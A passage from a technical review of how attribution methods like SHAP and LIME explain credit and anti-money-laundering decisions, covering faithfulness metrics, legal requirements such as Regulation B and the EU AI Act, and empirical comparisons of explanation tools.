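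In the OCBC system, the language model explains a score that another model has already produced. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), the language model instead recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate a money-laundering alert. It first receives policy passages, customer details, transactions and earlier cases, so the policy text can influence the recommendation. The search for policy passages favors the version in force and excludes superseded ones where possible. The language model must cite an item of evidence for each major claim.

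Torres and colleagues then change a fact, for instance by removing a payment link to a high-risk party, and check whether the recommendation and cited evidence change to match. On synthetic data, the system scored 0.98 for citation validity, 0.88 for how well the evidence supported its claims and 0.76 on the changed-fact test. The scores measure different things, but the gap between the first and last suggests that a system can cite real passages and still give reasons that do not track its recommendation.

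### Rule engines

A rule engine applies written if-then rules and records which ones fired. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) gives a lending example in which the engine traces a denial to the rule on debt-to-income ratios and the applicant's ratio. The engine needs no attribution because the rule that fired is the reason for the decision.

A rule engine can cite a clause if someone has attached one to the rule. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an engine for UK legislation in which each criterion has a document identifier, a section reference and a direct quotation. A person can see which values the engine tested and, where the law offers alternatives, which ones the case satisfied.

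A language model writes the rules from the legislation and adds the citations as it goes. Other software then checks the citations against the source in several stages, the last of which accepts a passage with a similar meaning. That stage may occasionally attach a rule to a closely related but wrong clause. The mistake would affect every case the rule decides, but an expert could correct it before the system decides any.

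### Inferring compliance from text

Some software tries to decide whether a document satisfies a clause. In *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025) treat this as natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. They pair a GDPR requirement with a sentence from a data processing agreement, the contract between a company that holds personal data and a firm that processes it. The model labels the pair as compliant or not. On 1,511 pairs from real agreements, their best model had an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 would mean it found every compliant pair and labelled no others as compliant.

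Another test covered inference over several steps, in which a chain leads from a requirement to a claim, then to an argument, then to evidence. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, unless the model also received the intermediate steps. Language models generated these chains, so it is unclear how well the result applies to real audits.

The method checks only what a document promises, so it would not detect a firm that promises in a contract to help a client consult the regulator and later refuses. If applied to denial letters, it could confirm that a letter contains the kind of statement a clause requires, but not that the statement is true of the model. Because the compliance checker is also a learned model, Ikhwantri and Marijan had to compute attributions for its verdicts, using SHAP and LIME among other methods, and test those for faithfulness too.

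### Mapping explanation methods to legal texts

The systems above connect individual reasons to rules, while other researchers have asked whether a whole method, such as SHAP, suits a legal duty to explain. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul listed the properties that each of several AI Act articles seems to require of an explanation. They rated ten methods on each property from 1 to 5 and weighted the ratings by how firmly the article requires the property. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP and LIME compare as follows.

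| Property | Weight | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only features that affected the output | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Omits only features that did not | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Stays similar when the input changes slightly | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Resists deliberate manipulation | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Uses few features | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first two properties form the faithfulness group, the next two form the robustness group, and the last is a group by itself. The formula takes the weighted average within each group, divides each average by 5, and averages the three results. SHAP's group scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so its overall score is 0.80, the highest of the ten methods. LIME scores 0.40.

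The ratings are less exact than the formula. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and Sovrano and colleagues revised all of them using published research. The ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods compared. Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 left the ranking of methods the same, but they did not vary the ratings in that test. They say the scores do not prove compliance.

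Even a perfect rating would describe the method rather than a particular letter. SHAP's score of 5 for omitting only irrelevant features assumes exact values for the full set of features, so it doesn't hold for a letter that lists only the top three. The score also doesn't reflect the lender's choice of reference profile, which can change the leading reason.

Uddin and Aziz (2026) make a bolder connection in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*. They tested several models on 590,540 online transactions and mapped the models' SHAP outputs to 2011 US guidance on how banks should test, document and monitor models. The Federal Reserve issued this guidance as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. Uddin and Aziz argue that SHAP directly addresses three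 of the guidance's four requirements: conceptual soundness, outcome analysis and the documentation of limitations.

Uddin and Aziz ran two SHAP programs on the same neural network and compared how each ranked the features. The Spearman correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A bank could therefore document different leading features for the same model depending on which program it ran. Uddin and Aziz conclude that the two programs are not interchangeable. They recommend relying instead on the explanations of a tree-based model, whose rankings barely changed across 30 random samples of transactions.

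Another model, a graph neural network, had perfectly stable rankings, but they covered 64 internal quantities the network computed, not the original transaction features. These quantities have no everyday meaning, so a bank could not state one as a reason, let alone link it to a clause.

The guidance they cite is also no longer in force. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded Bulletin 2011-12 along with older guidance on credit scoring models. The new text mentions interpretability measures as a way to assess conceptual soundness, which supports part of the mapping. But it defines outcomes analysis as comparing a model's outputs with what actually happened. SHAP does not fit that definition because it breaks down an output without knowledge of whether the transaction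 was fraudulent.

The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and it leaves out generative AI and purely rule-based software. If a US bank copied the OCBC system, the guidance would cover the model that scores customers but not the language model that writes the red flags.

Citations can go out of date quickly. *Pramana* (May 2026), which proposes a way to verify claims made by AI agents, still mapped its method to SR 11-7. For consumer lending, it relied on the CFPB's 2023 circular, which the Bureau had withdrawn a year earlier.

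### The chain from model to clause

A stated reason that cites a clause depends on three links, each of which can fail while the others hold: from the model to the attribution, from the attribution to the reason, and from the reason to the clause.

| Link | What has to be true | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Model to attribution | The numbers reflect how the model produced this score | A poor approximation, or a reference profile that does not suit the question |
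| Attribution to reason | The words describe the factors that mattered most | A list that is too short, the nearest checklist entry, or a claim that a language model added |
| Reason to clause | The provision is in force and set the test that the decision-maker applied | A similar but wrong passage, a superseded version, or a clause that only requires an explanation |

In the invented case, the lender could correctly attribute 14 points to card use but then print the wrong reason, "excessive obligations in relation to income". A search of the lender's policy might well return a genuine paragraph about debt and income, which the letter would then cite in support of the false reason.

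Verifying the facts does not fix such a chain. The *Pramana* proposal would tie each reason in an adverse action notice to a check that anyone with access could rerun against the underlying data. The check could confirm that the woman had three late payments, but not that they lowered her score by 21 points. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) similarly treats conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits as separate questions for records of institutional decisions. A record can have every required field filled in and still misstate why the decision-maker acted.

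A rule engine makes the last link exact, but only for the step that the rule performs. Suppose the invented lender uses an engine with the rule "decline if the score is below 620" and a citation to its credit policy. The engine correctly reports that the rule fired on a score of 588, but a learned model produced that score, and the engine's report doesn't explain how. Citing the score is not enough under Regulation B, so the lender still needs attributions, and the engine doesn't make those any more exact.

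The same limit applies when a model supplies facts instead of a score. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) describes an engine that helps human reviewers decide whether a health insurance policy covers a procedure. In one example, the engine highlights a rule because the procedure concerns both pregnancy and maternity care. A language model had assigned those attributes beforehand. If it had assigned them wrongly, the engine would have highlighted the wrong rule with an equally clear trace. The system assigns attributes once for each procedure code and reuses them, so the error would recur whenever a reviewer looked up that procedure.

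## What it means for a list of reasons to be faithful

The invented letter can be no more accurate than the attributions behind it, and researchers disagree about what makes an attribution accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They were writing about software that processes text, but the definition applies equally well to a credit score.

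Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the model did, so a critic who searches long enough will find an input for which the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, on which models and for which kinds of input. A lender might find that its reasons are accurate for applicants with one serious problem on file and less accurate for those with several problems that interact.

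### Plausible, lawful, stable and true explanations

People most often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but false explanation for the model's reasoning. They also imagine a system that answers questions and highlights words in the text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users perform better because they learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though no highlight reflects what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that no test of faithfulness should include human approval or user performance.

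*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measured both properties on seven collections of text in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. On reading-comprehension questions, attention weights, which are numbers inside a text model that set how much it draws on each word, scored 0.244 for agreement with the human markings, where 1 is perfect. LIME scored 0.208. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.213 on average, compared with 0.036 for attention and 0.029 for random words. The more plausible explanation was therefore barely better than chance at finding the words the model relied on.

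Legal correctness is also separate from faithfulness. If a model lowers the scores of divorced applicants, a list of reasons that names marital status is faithful, but the decision it describes is unlawful. If an application passes the model and a loan officer then refuses it, Regulation B requires the notice to give the officer's reasons, so even a flawless account of the model's score would be the wrong thing to include.

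An explanation is stable if small changes to the input leave it roughly the same. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure stability by the largest change in an explanation that a small change in the input can cause. They point out that a constant explanation is the most stable. A lender that gave every declined applicant the reason "late payments" would get a perfect score for stability.

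A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly even when the input barely changes. Suppose a model adds a single penalty if card use exceeds 80% or if late payments reach three. One applicant has used 81% of her limits and paid late twice, while another has used 79% and paid late three times. Their records and scores are almost identical, but the first incurred the penalty through card use and the second through late payments. Many tests rest on the assumption that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg record without defending. The assumption is false for these two applicants, but it is still a reasonable default, since Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing usually made explanations both more stable and more accurate.

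Finally, a faithful explanation can be false about the world. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) makes this point about counterfactuals, which describe only what a system "believes" and require no knowledge of what causes what. Suppose a credit bureau put a stranger's late payment in the woman's file, and the model took off points for it. A faithful list would include late payments even though she always paid on time. If the lender left the item out because it was untrue, she would not learn about the error from the list.

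A reason's label can be incomplete even when the attribution behind it is correct. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal faithfulness, which is whether an attribution correctly predicts the effect of changing a variable, from semantic faithfulness, which is whether the variable's label describes what it contains. They give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. A credit factor called "shopping pattern" could also carry information its label omits, and a reader of the letter would have no way to tell.

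### Three ways to put a number on it

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and observe the model's output. They use a score, s, that is higher when the model more strongly supports the decision being explained. For a loan denial, s could be the predicted chance of default, which rises as scores on the invented lender's 620-point scale fall.

Yeh and colleagues' measure, infidelity, tests whether attributions predict how much the score will change:

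$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^{2}\Bigr]$$

Here x is the applicant's record, φ is the list of attributions, and I is a change that the tester draws at random from a set they have chosen and subtracts from the record. The term $I^{\top}\phi$ is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the expression in square brackets is the actual drop. The measure is the average squared difference between the two, so zero is best.

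The two-feature applicant from the discussion of Shapley values shows how much depends on the tester's choice. Her log-odds were 2.5 above the reference. Restoring only her utilization to the reference value lowers her log-odds by 2.0, restoring only the length of her credit history lowers them by 1.5, and restoring both lowers them by 2.5. The table compares her Shapley values with the slopes LIME would give, counting each feature as 1 if it is adverse and 0 otherwise.

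| Changes the tester makes | Infidelity of Shapley values (1.5 and 1.0) | Infidelity of local slopes (2.0 and 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both features together | 0 | 1.00 |

Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the attributions with the least infidelity depend on the changes tested. They are the model's gradient (its slope in each feature) for vanishingly small changes to one feature, and the Shapley values for one particular mix of larger changes. A lender's report of low infidelity therefore gives very little information unless it lists the changes tested.

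The other two measures, from DeYoung and colleagues, apply to a selected set of features, R, without numerical weights. They suit a letter that lists reasons but not how much each one mattered.

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})\qquad\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The record $x^{R}$ keeps only the features named in R, and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps everything except them. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the named features remain. A low value is better because it means those features nearly support the decision by themselves. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the named features are removed. A high value is better because it means the decision depended on them.

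DeYoung and colleagues test faithfulness by deleting words from a text. A lender can't delete an applicant's income, so it has to substitute a value from a reference profile, and the choice of profile then affects the test as well as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues do not present their measures as the best available, and they call the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### The same model, opposite rankings

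Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model uses three yes-or-no facts: A, a past bankruptcy; B, an account more than 90 days past due; and C, many recent applications for credit. The predicted chance of default is 0.05, plus 0.8 if at least one of A and B is true, plus 0.1 if C is true. All three are true of one applicant, so her predicted chance is 0.95, and the lender may give only one reason.

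| Reason named | Score with only this fact | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this fact | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bankruptcy | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C, recent applications | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the reasons differently, though both are calculated correctly. The bankruptcy ranks first on sufficiency because it almost produces the score by itself. Its comprehensiveness is zero because the past-due account would have triggered the same penalty without it. Recent applications rank first on comprehensiveness only because nothing else in the file duplicates them.

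The two measures still disagree when the list is longer. With two reasons, A and C together are better on sufficiency (0 versus 0.10), while A and B together are better on comprehensiveness (0.80 versus 0.10).

Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity can also disagree with other measures of faithfulness. They constructed a model with four features, one input that scores 20, and three sets of attributions, each of which selects its two highest-ranked features.

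| Attributions | Features selected | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure gives a different top result. In this model, the presence of a feature never lowers the score. Credit modelers often impose a condition like this to keep denials intelligible, but it does not prevent these reversals.

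### An incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers share a requirement for faithfulness, that an explanation be accurate about the model's behavior, but that someone must specify missing details before anyone can measure it. They distinguish the resulting differences between measures from those that arise because one measure is inaccurate, as can happen with two thermometers, or because people use one word for rival ideas, as often happens in arguments about fairness.

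They write a test of an explanation, e, in the general form

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

The distribution ν determines which comparisons, ω, to make between the real input and altered ones. The rule ℓ gives a value for the model's response to each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines these values into one number. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, and its value is the drop in the model's score. Infidelity is the average squared error of the explanation's predictions over many comparisons.

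Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some rank an explanation higher if its attributions track the size of score changes. Others rank a list higher if disturbing its features changes the score. The rest rank it higher if those features keep the score up by themselves or if disturbing everything else leaves the score unchanged.

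The argument has two supports of unequal strength. One is that all eight tests judge an explanation by the model's scores on the real input and on altered inputs. But Shanklin and colleagues included only tests that use this evidence, and excluded any that change the model itself, such as one that removes a feature and retrains the model without it. Part of the agreement therefore comes from how the tests were chosen, and they limit their conclusion to tests of this kind.

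The stronger argument is that a list such as "late payments, card use, time in current job" is ambiguous. It may mean that the denial depended on those facts or that they were enough to produce it. As in the model with A, B and C, one of these can be true when the other is false, so a reader has to choose a meaning before checking the list for accuracy.

Shanklin and colleagues hold that the context supplies the meaning, and that the tester should work it out from the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. In a 2021 paper that they discuss, Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement incomplete, but they proposed to complete it by judging an explanation against the causal story that people read into it. This standard would be demanding for a denial letter, because many applicants will read a list of reasons as a list of things to fix.

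More worryingly, a lender could run several tests and report the one its method passes. The measures leave room to argue over whether bankruptcy or recent applications should come first, but none of them would favor a reason that had no effect on the score. Suppose the lender names a fourth fact that the model ignores. That fact has a sufficiency of 0.90 and a comprehensiveness of 0, so it beats neither A nor C on either measure, and any weight on it increases infidelity.

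### Faithfulness to the internal computation

Some researchers think that testing inputs and outputs cannot establish faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires a step-by-step explanation whose intermediate values closely match those the network computes at each layer. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts the same definition and describes most after-the-fact methods as accounts of surface behavior.

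Suppose one lender's small program adds 0.8 to an applicant's score if it finds a bankruptcy or a past-due account. It checks for a bankruptcy first and, if it finds one, skips the second check. Another lender's program applies the same rule but checks for the past-due account first. The two programs give every applicant the same score, so their infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are the same too. But for an applicant with both problems, the first program never reads the past-due account and the second never reads the bankruptcy. Jacovi and Goldberg found that one family of tests relies on the assumption that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions, which would mean these two programs reason alike.

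US credit law partly supports the internal view. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, reasons must describe factors "actually considered or scored", and a fact that triggers automatic denial must appear in the notice. The first lender did not consider the past-due account, so naming it as a reason would be hard to defend, however well it scored on sufficiency.

The law covers only the steps in a decision that a lender could name, such as a score, a cutoff or an officer's review. It does not require the lender to describe how a factor counted against the applicant. A three-item list also has no intermediate steps to compare with the layers of a neural network. Almost every notice would therefore fail a test of full explanatory faithfulness, and the test would not help anyone choose between two notices.

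Complete knowledge of a model's workings would not settle the order of the reasons either. The formula with A, B and C is fully visible, and people can still dispute which fact to name. The internal view can exclude facts that a program never read, but it doesn't determine how to rank the facts it did read. It is still a rival standard of accuracy, so Shanklin and colleagues' claim that researchers share one standard is convincing only for tests based on outputs.

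### Inputs the model was trained to handle

A test can also mislead if the altered records are unlike anything the model has learned from. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models for interpretability, therefore include two conditions in their definition of faithfulness. Agreement requires the attributions to predict the effect of a change within a stated tolerance. Validity requires the change to be a kind the developers trained the model on or explicitly prepared it for.

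Many tests of text models fail the second condition. They replace a word with zeros or a random word and treat the change in output as the effect of removing the original. If the model wasn't trained on such inputs, the change may show only how it extrapolates. Guide Labs trained its own model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text in which some words are masked. Masked words are therefore ordinary inputs for Steerling-8B, and masking a word is a fair way to test what the model does without it.

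Suppose every bankrupt borrower in the training data for the model with A, B and C also had a past-due account. Testing sufficiency requires the score of a borrower with a bankruptcy and nothing else adverse. A program with a written formula returns 0.85, but a learned model was trained on no such borrowers, so its score could be almost anything. The apparent faithfulness of "bankruptcy" would then depend on that unreliable score.

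Lenders have partial remedies. Switching related features as a group avoids impossible records. A lender could also copy the masking approach by blanking out fields during training. The blanks would have to be random, because if they came mainly from applicants who left a field empty, and those applicants defaulted more often, "unknown" would carry its own penalty instead of representing absence.

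An applicant wants to know how the model treated her record, and the model's output on records that no applicant could submit is poor evidence of that, though a security tester might want to know it. The comparisons used to produce a list of reasons should therefore involve only valid records. This requirement isn't sufficient, because many valid comparisons usually remain and they can give different lists.

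Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any other, and this caution also applies to models like Steerling-8B. They point out that researchers once described attention mechanisms as inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### Which reasons are principal

Regulation B requires creditors to give the "principal" reasons, but *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* notes that neither the statute nor the regulation defines the word well. According to the paper, respecting an applicant could mean telling her which factors dominated the decision, whether or not she can change them, or telling her which changes would get a different result. Creditors have no natural way to choose between these, and most never discuss the choice.

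The two ideas conflict in Shanklin and colleagues' earlier example of interacting factors. A short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the applicant's log-odds only when they occur together. With late payments and inquiries included, her total is 9.5 above the reference.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop if the lender corrects this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
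| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In a notice with two reasons, the lender lists late payments and inquiries if it ranks reasons by Shapley value, but credit history and utilization if it ranks them by the effect of a single correction.

The Shapley ranking has the advantage of dividing responsibility without counting anything twice. The last column counts the interaction in full in two rows, so it adds up to 13.5, more than the whole gap. If "principal reason" means a factor with one of the largest shares of the gap, the Shapley ranking follows. But Regulation B does not require that reading. The notice does not report shares, and the duty to disclose the actual principal reasons does not specify how to treat a joint effect.

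The argument for ranking by correction is that the notice is meant to educate the applicant. The Shapley list leaves out the two facts whose correction would help this applicant most, so if her utilization figure were misreported, she would have no reason to check it.

Correction is harder to apply when a letter gives more than one reason. Fixing both credit history and utilization removes only 4, because fixing either one already ends the interaction. Fixing late payments and inquiries removes 5.5. The most useful pair, late payments and one of the two interacting factors, removes 7 and also has the highest comprehensiveness. Late payments and inquiries rank first on sufficiency, as they do under the Shapley rule. A lender could defend three different letters about the same applicant, but if she needed a drop of 7 to qualify, only one of them would list changes that get her approved.

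In the opposite case, either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as in the model with A, B and C. Correcting only the bankruptcy or only the past-due account changes nothing, so a ranking by single corrections puts recent applications first. A letter based on that ranking would omit a penalty of 0.8 and report one of 0.1. This is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's instruction that a creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Shapley values do better here, giving 0.4 each to the bankruptcy and the past-due account and 0.1 to the applications. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against the Shapley ranking in the first case but don't provide a general rule to replace it.

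The lender could treat the interacting pair as a single reason, much as Nair and colleagues merge related features. "Short credit history combined with heavy card use" would receive the full 4, and the bankruptcy and past-due account would jointly receive 0.8, so both pairs would lead their lists. But the lender would first have to find the interactions, and if many of them overlap, the merged reasons could become too broad to mean anything. The applicant also wouldn't know whether she had to fix one half of the pair, as in the first case, or both, as in the second.

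The CFPB's methods are of little use for interactions. Both of its examples look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average, which assumes that each factor has its own score, as it does in a scorecard. In a model with interactions, a factor has no score of its own until someone decides how to divide the joint effects, and how to divide them is disputed. The CFPB also allows other methods that produce "substantially similar" results, but for the same reason, it is unclear what this would require of such a model.

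Shanklin and colleagues also identified the faithfulness test that the Wells Fargo procedure implicitly satisfies. The tester resets a random group of factors to the reference profile, then records how far the score falls and what fraction of the notice's reasons were in the group. The higher the correlation between those two numbers over all such draws, the better the notice does. The test gives the most weight to groups that contain very few factors or nearly all of them. Among notices that list k reasons, the one listing the factors with the k largest Baseline Shapley values always has the highest correlation.

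This equivalence makes the bank's method easier to question, because accepting the ranking means accepting those particular weights and that use of correlation. Shanklin and colleagues examine only the choice of weights and reference profile, and leave justifying the rest to future work.

### The case for a reference near the approval line

They do hold that the reference profile should be close to the line between approval and denial. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with an application that would have passed. The first of the CFPB's two methods makes that comparison. An applicant who wants to improve also needs to know where she fell short of qualifying, not how she differs from an ideal customer. In the Wells Fargo demonstration, the reference was so safe that most of the gap between it and the applicant lay on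 the approved side of the cutoff. Nair and colleagues' procedure would also work with a reference on the line, so this criticism applies to their illustration, not the method.

The argument is persuasive if the goal is to educate the applicant, but the law permits this reference group without requiring it, and the CFPB's second method compares the applicant with all applicants. *The Hidden Assumptions* also gives a reason to prefer a broader comparison: an applicant who hears only where she narrowly fell short may never learn that other facts counted heavily against her in the model.

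The interacting example shows how this can happen. Suppose the cutoff is 6 above the original reference, and the lender uses the applicant's own record with low utilization as the nearest approved profile. That profile scores 5.5 on the same scale. Measured against it, utilization accounts for the entire gap of 4, and late payments and inquiries account for none of it because the new reference has them too. The letter would list utilization as the only reason, and lowering it would be good advice for the applicant.

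A regulator who wanted to know everything that influenced the decision would learn much less from this comparison. If one of the shared facts were a proxy for race, the comparison would remove it from the list. An average over applicants who just passed, as in the CFPB's first method, lies between the two extremes. It is close to the approval line, but the lender does not tailor it to the applicant, so her late payments would drop off the list only if the applicants who just passed had typically paid late as often as she did.

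## How well attribution lists reflect the model in tests

Once a lender has chosen a reference profile, it can check whether the reasons its software lists match how its model behaves. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) ran this check on several tools, giving each the same credit models and denied applicants. The study, a joint project of Stanford University and the US nonprofit FinRegLab, first appeared in 2022 and uses older credit records, so its numbers describe an earlier generation of tools.

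### The FinRegLab experiment

The team used credit bureau records of people who applied for a new card between November 2011 and May 2012. Its models predicted whether an applicant would go bankrupt, fall seriously behind on any card or have a card debt written off within 24 months. About 15% of the applicants with a known outcome did. The team trained the models on roughly 313,000 records and tested them on 338,000 others.

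| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost (a large set of decision trees) | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The team called the first two models simple and the other two complex.

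Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five supplied reasons for denials, and the team added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. The published results do not show which company gave which answers. The simulated lender denied anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%, and each tool had to name the four features behind each of 3,000 denials.

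Blattner and colleagues had no list of true reasons to compare these with, so they used two indirect tests. In the nearest-neighbor test, they found another applicant with almost the same values on the four named features and checked whether the model denied that person too. This resembles sufficiency because it tests whether the named features are enough to support the decision. In the perturbation test, they improved the four features and measured how far the predicted risk fell, which is closer to comprehensiveness. As a control, they ran both tests on four randomly chosen features.

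The nearest-neighbor test can pass a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model relies on missed mortgage payments, but a tool names missed card payments. People who match the applicant on missed card payments have often missed mortgage payments too, so the model denies them as well. To catch such errors, the team also perturbed the features most correlated with the named ones and compared the effects.

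| Features chosen by | Complex models: neighbors approved | Complex models: change in default risk | Logistic regression: neighbors approved | Logistic regression: change in default risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Chance | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

With a faithful tool, few neighbors should be approved and risk should fall a lot. On the complex models, the four SHAP tools in the first row always beat the random and the correlated features. LIME beat random features in only 56% of the perturbation comparisons. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by absolute size, which can put a feature that helped the applicant on the list of reasons for denial. For one of these two, 24% of neighbors were approved.

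The order partly reversed for logistic regression. SHAP still did better on the nearest-neighbor test, but improving LIME's features lowered the risk more than improving SHAP's. A lender could therefore cite a real test result to defend either method for a simple model.

Even when the team improved the four features named by the better SHAP tools, the complex models approved only 13% of the denied applicants on average. The rate was low because each of several hundred features contributes a little, some applicants were far above the cutoff, and the team kept its changes within the range of the data. An applicant could reasonably read such a list as four features that counted against her, but not as a complete account of why the model denied her.

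The team also asked companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. Their suggestions worked for 80% of applicants under logistic regression, with an average of eight changes each. Under XGBoost, they worked for 36%, with an average of 62 changes each, and many of the changes were larger than any in the records. For about a third of applicants, a company's suggested changes involved none of the four features it had named as reasons.

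### How often the tools agreed

Blattner and colleagues also counted how many of the four named features two tools had in common.

| Pairs of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, features grouped by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| LIME | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| All pairs | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The paper concludes that most of the disagreement among the better tools disappears once related features are grouped. Only one of its three groupings supports this. That grouping sorts features into four types of loan product and raises the overlap between the better tools to 3.1 out of 4, but two lists can easily match when there are only four categories. Grouping features by what they describe, such as credit limit or age of account, uses 14 categories and still leaves almost two of the four reasons different. But the better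 tools did tend to choose related features. The average correlation between the features they named was 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

The same tool also gave different reasons for different models. The features that the better SHAP tools listed for XGBoost and for the larger neural network overlapped by only about 30%, although the two models were almost equally accurate. The models may rely on different facts, so this isn't necessarily an error. But two lenders could each give an applicant accurate reasons and have only about one in common.

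The credit bureau required the team to hide many feature names from the companies, so the study could not test how lenders turn features into the wording of a notice. FinRegLab's summary of the project, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), reports that no tool did best on every regulatory task.

More recent work suggests that agreement still depends on settings, such as the SHAP program in Uddin and Aziz's fraud study and the reference applicants in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation.

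### What analysts do when explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use these tools. Of these, 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most cared about which features came out on top, in what order and in which direction, and almost none compared the attributions themselves. The team turned these concerns into measures, the simplest of which is feature agreement:

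$$\text{Feature agreement}=\frac{|\,T_k(E_a)\cap T_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

Here $T_k(E)$ is the set of k features that explanation E ranks highest. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same direction in both. Signed rank agreement requires both conditions. In the invented loan case, the letter lists late payments, card use and time in current job. If another method listed card use, late payments and recent applications, all as adverse, feature agreement and sign agreement would each be two thirds, and rank agreement would be zero.

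The team compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on a model's gradients. Its tabular data covered 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each, and 4,937 US criminal defendants with seven. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple people. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, possibly because there were more features to rank. Disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression.

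Feature agreement looked better, but the team computed it for the top five of the defendants' seven features. Any two lists of five from seven share at least three features, and random lists share 3.6 on average, so the score can't fall below 0.6 and random lists average about 0.71.

Disagreement also doesn't show that either method is wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient measures how a tiny change to the applicant's record would affect her score, while SHAP divides the difference between her score and an average score among the features in her record.

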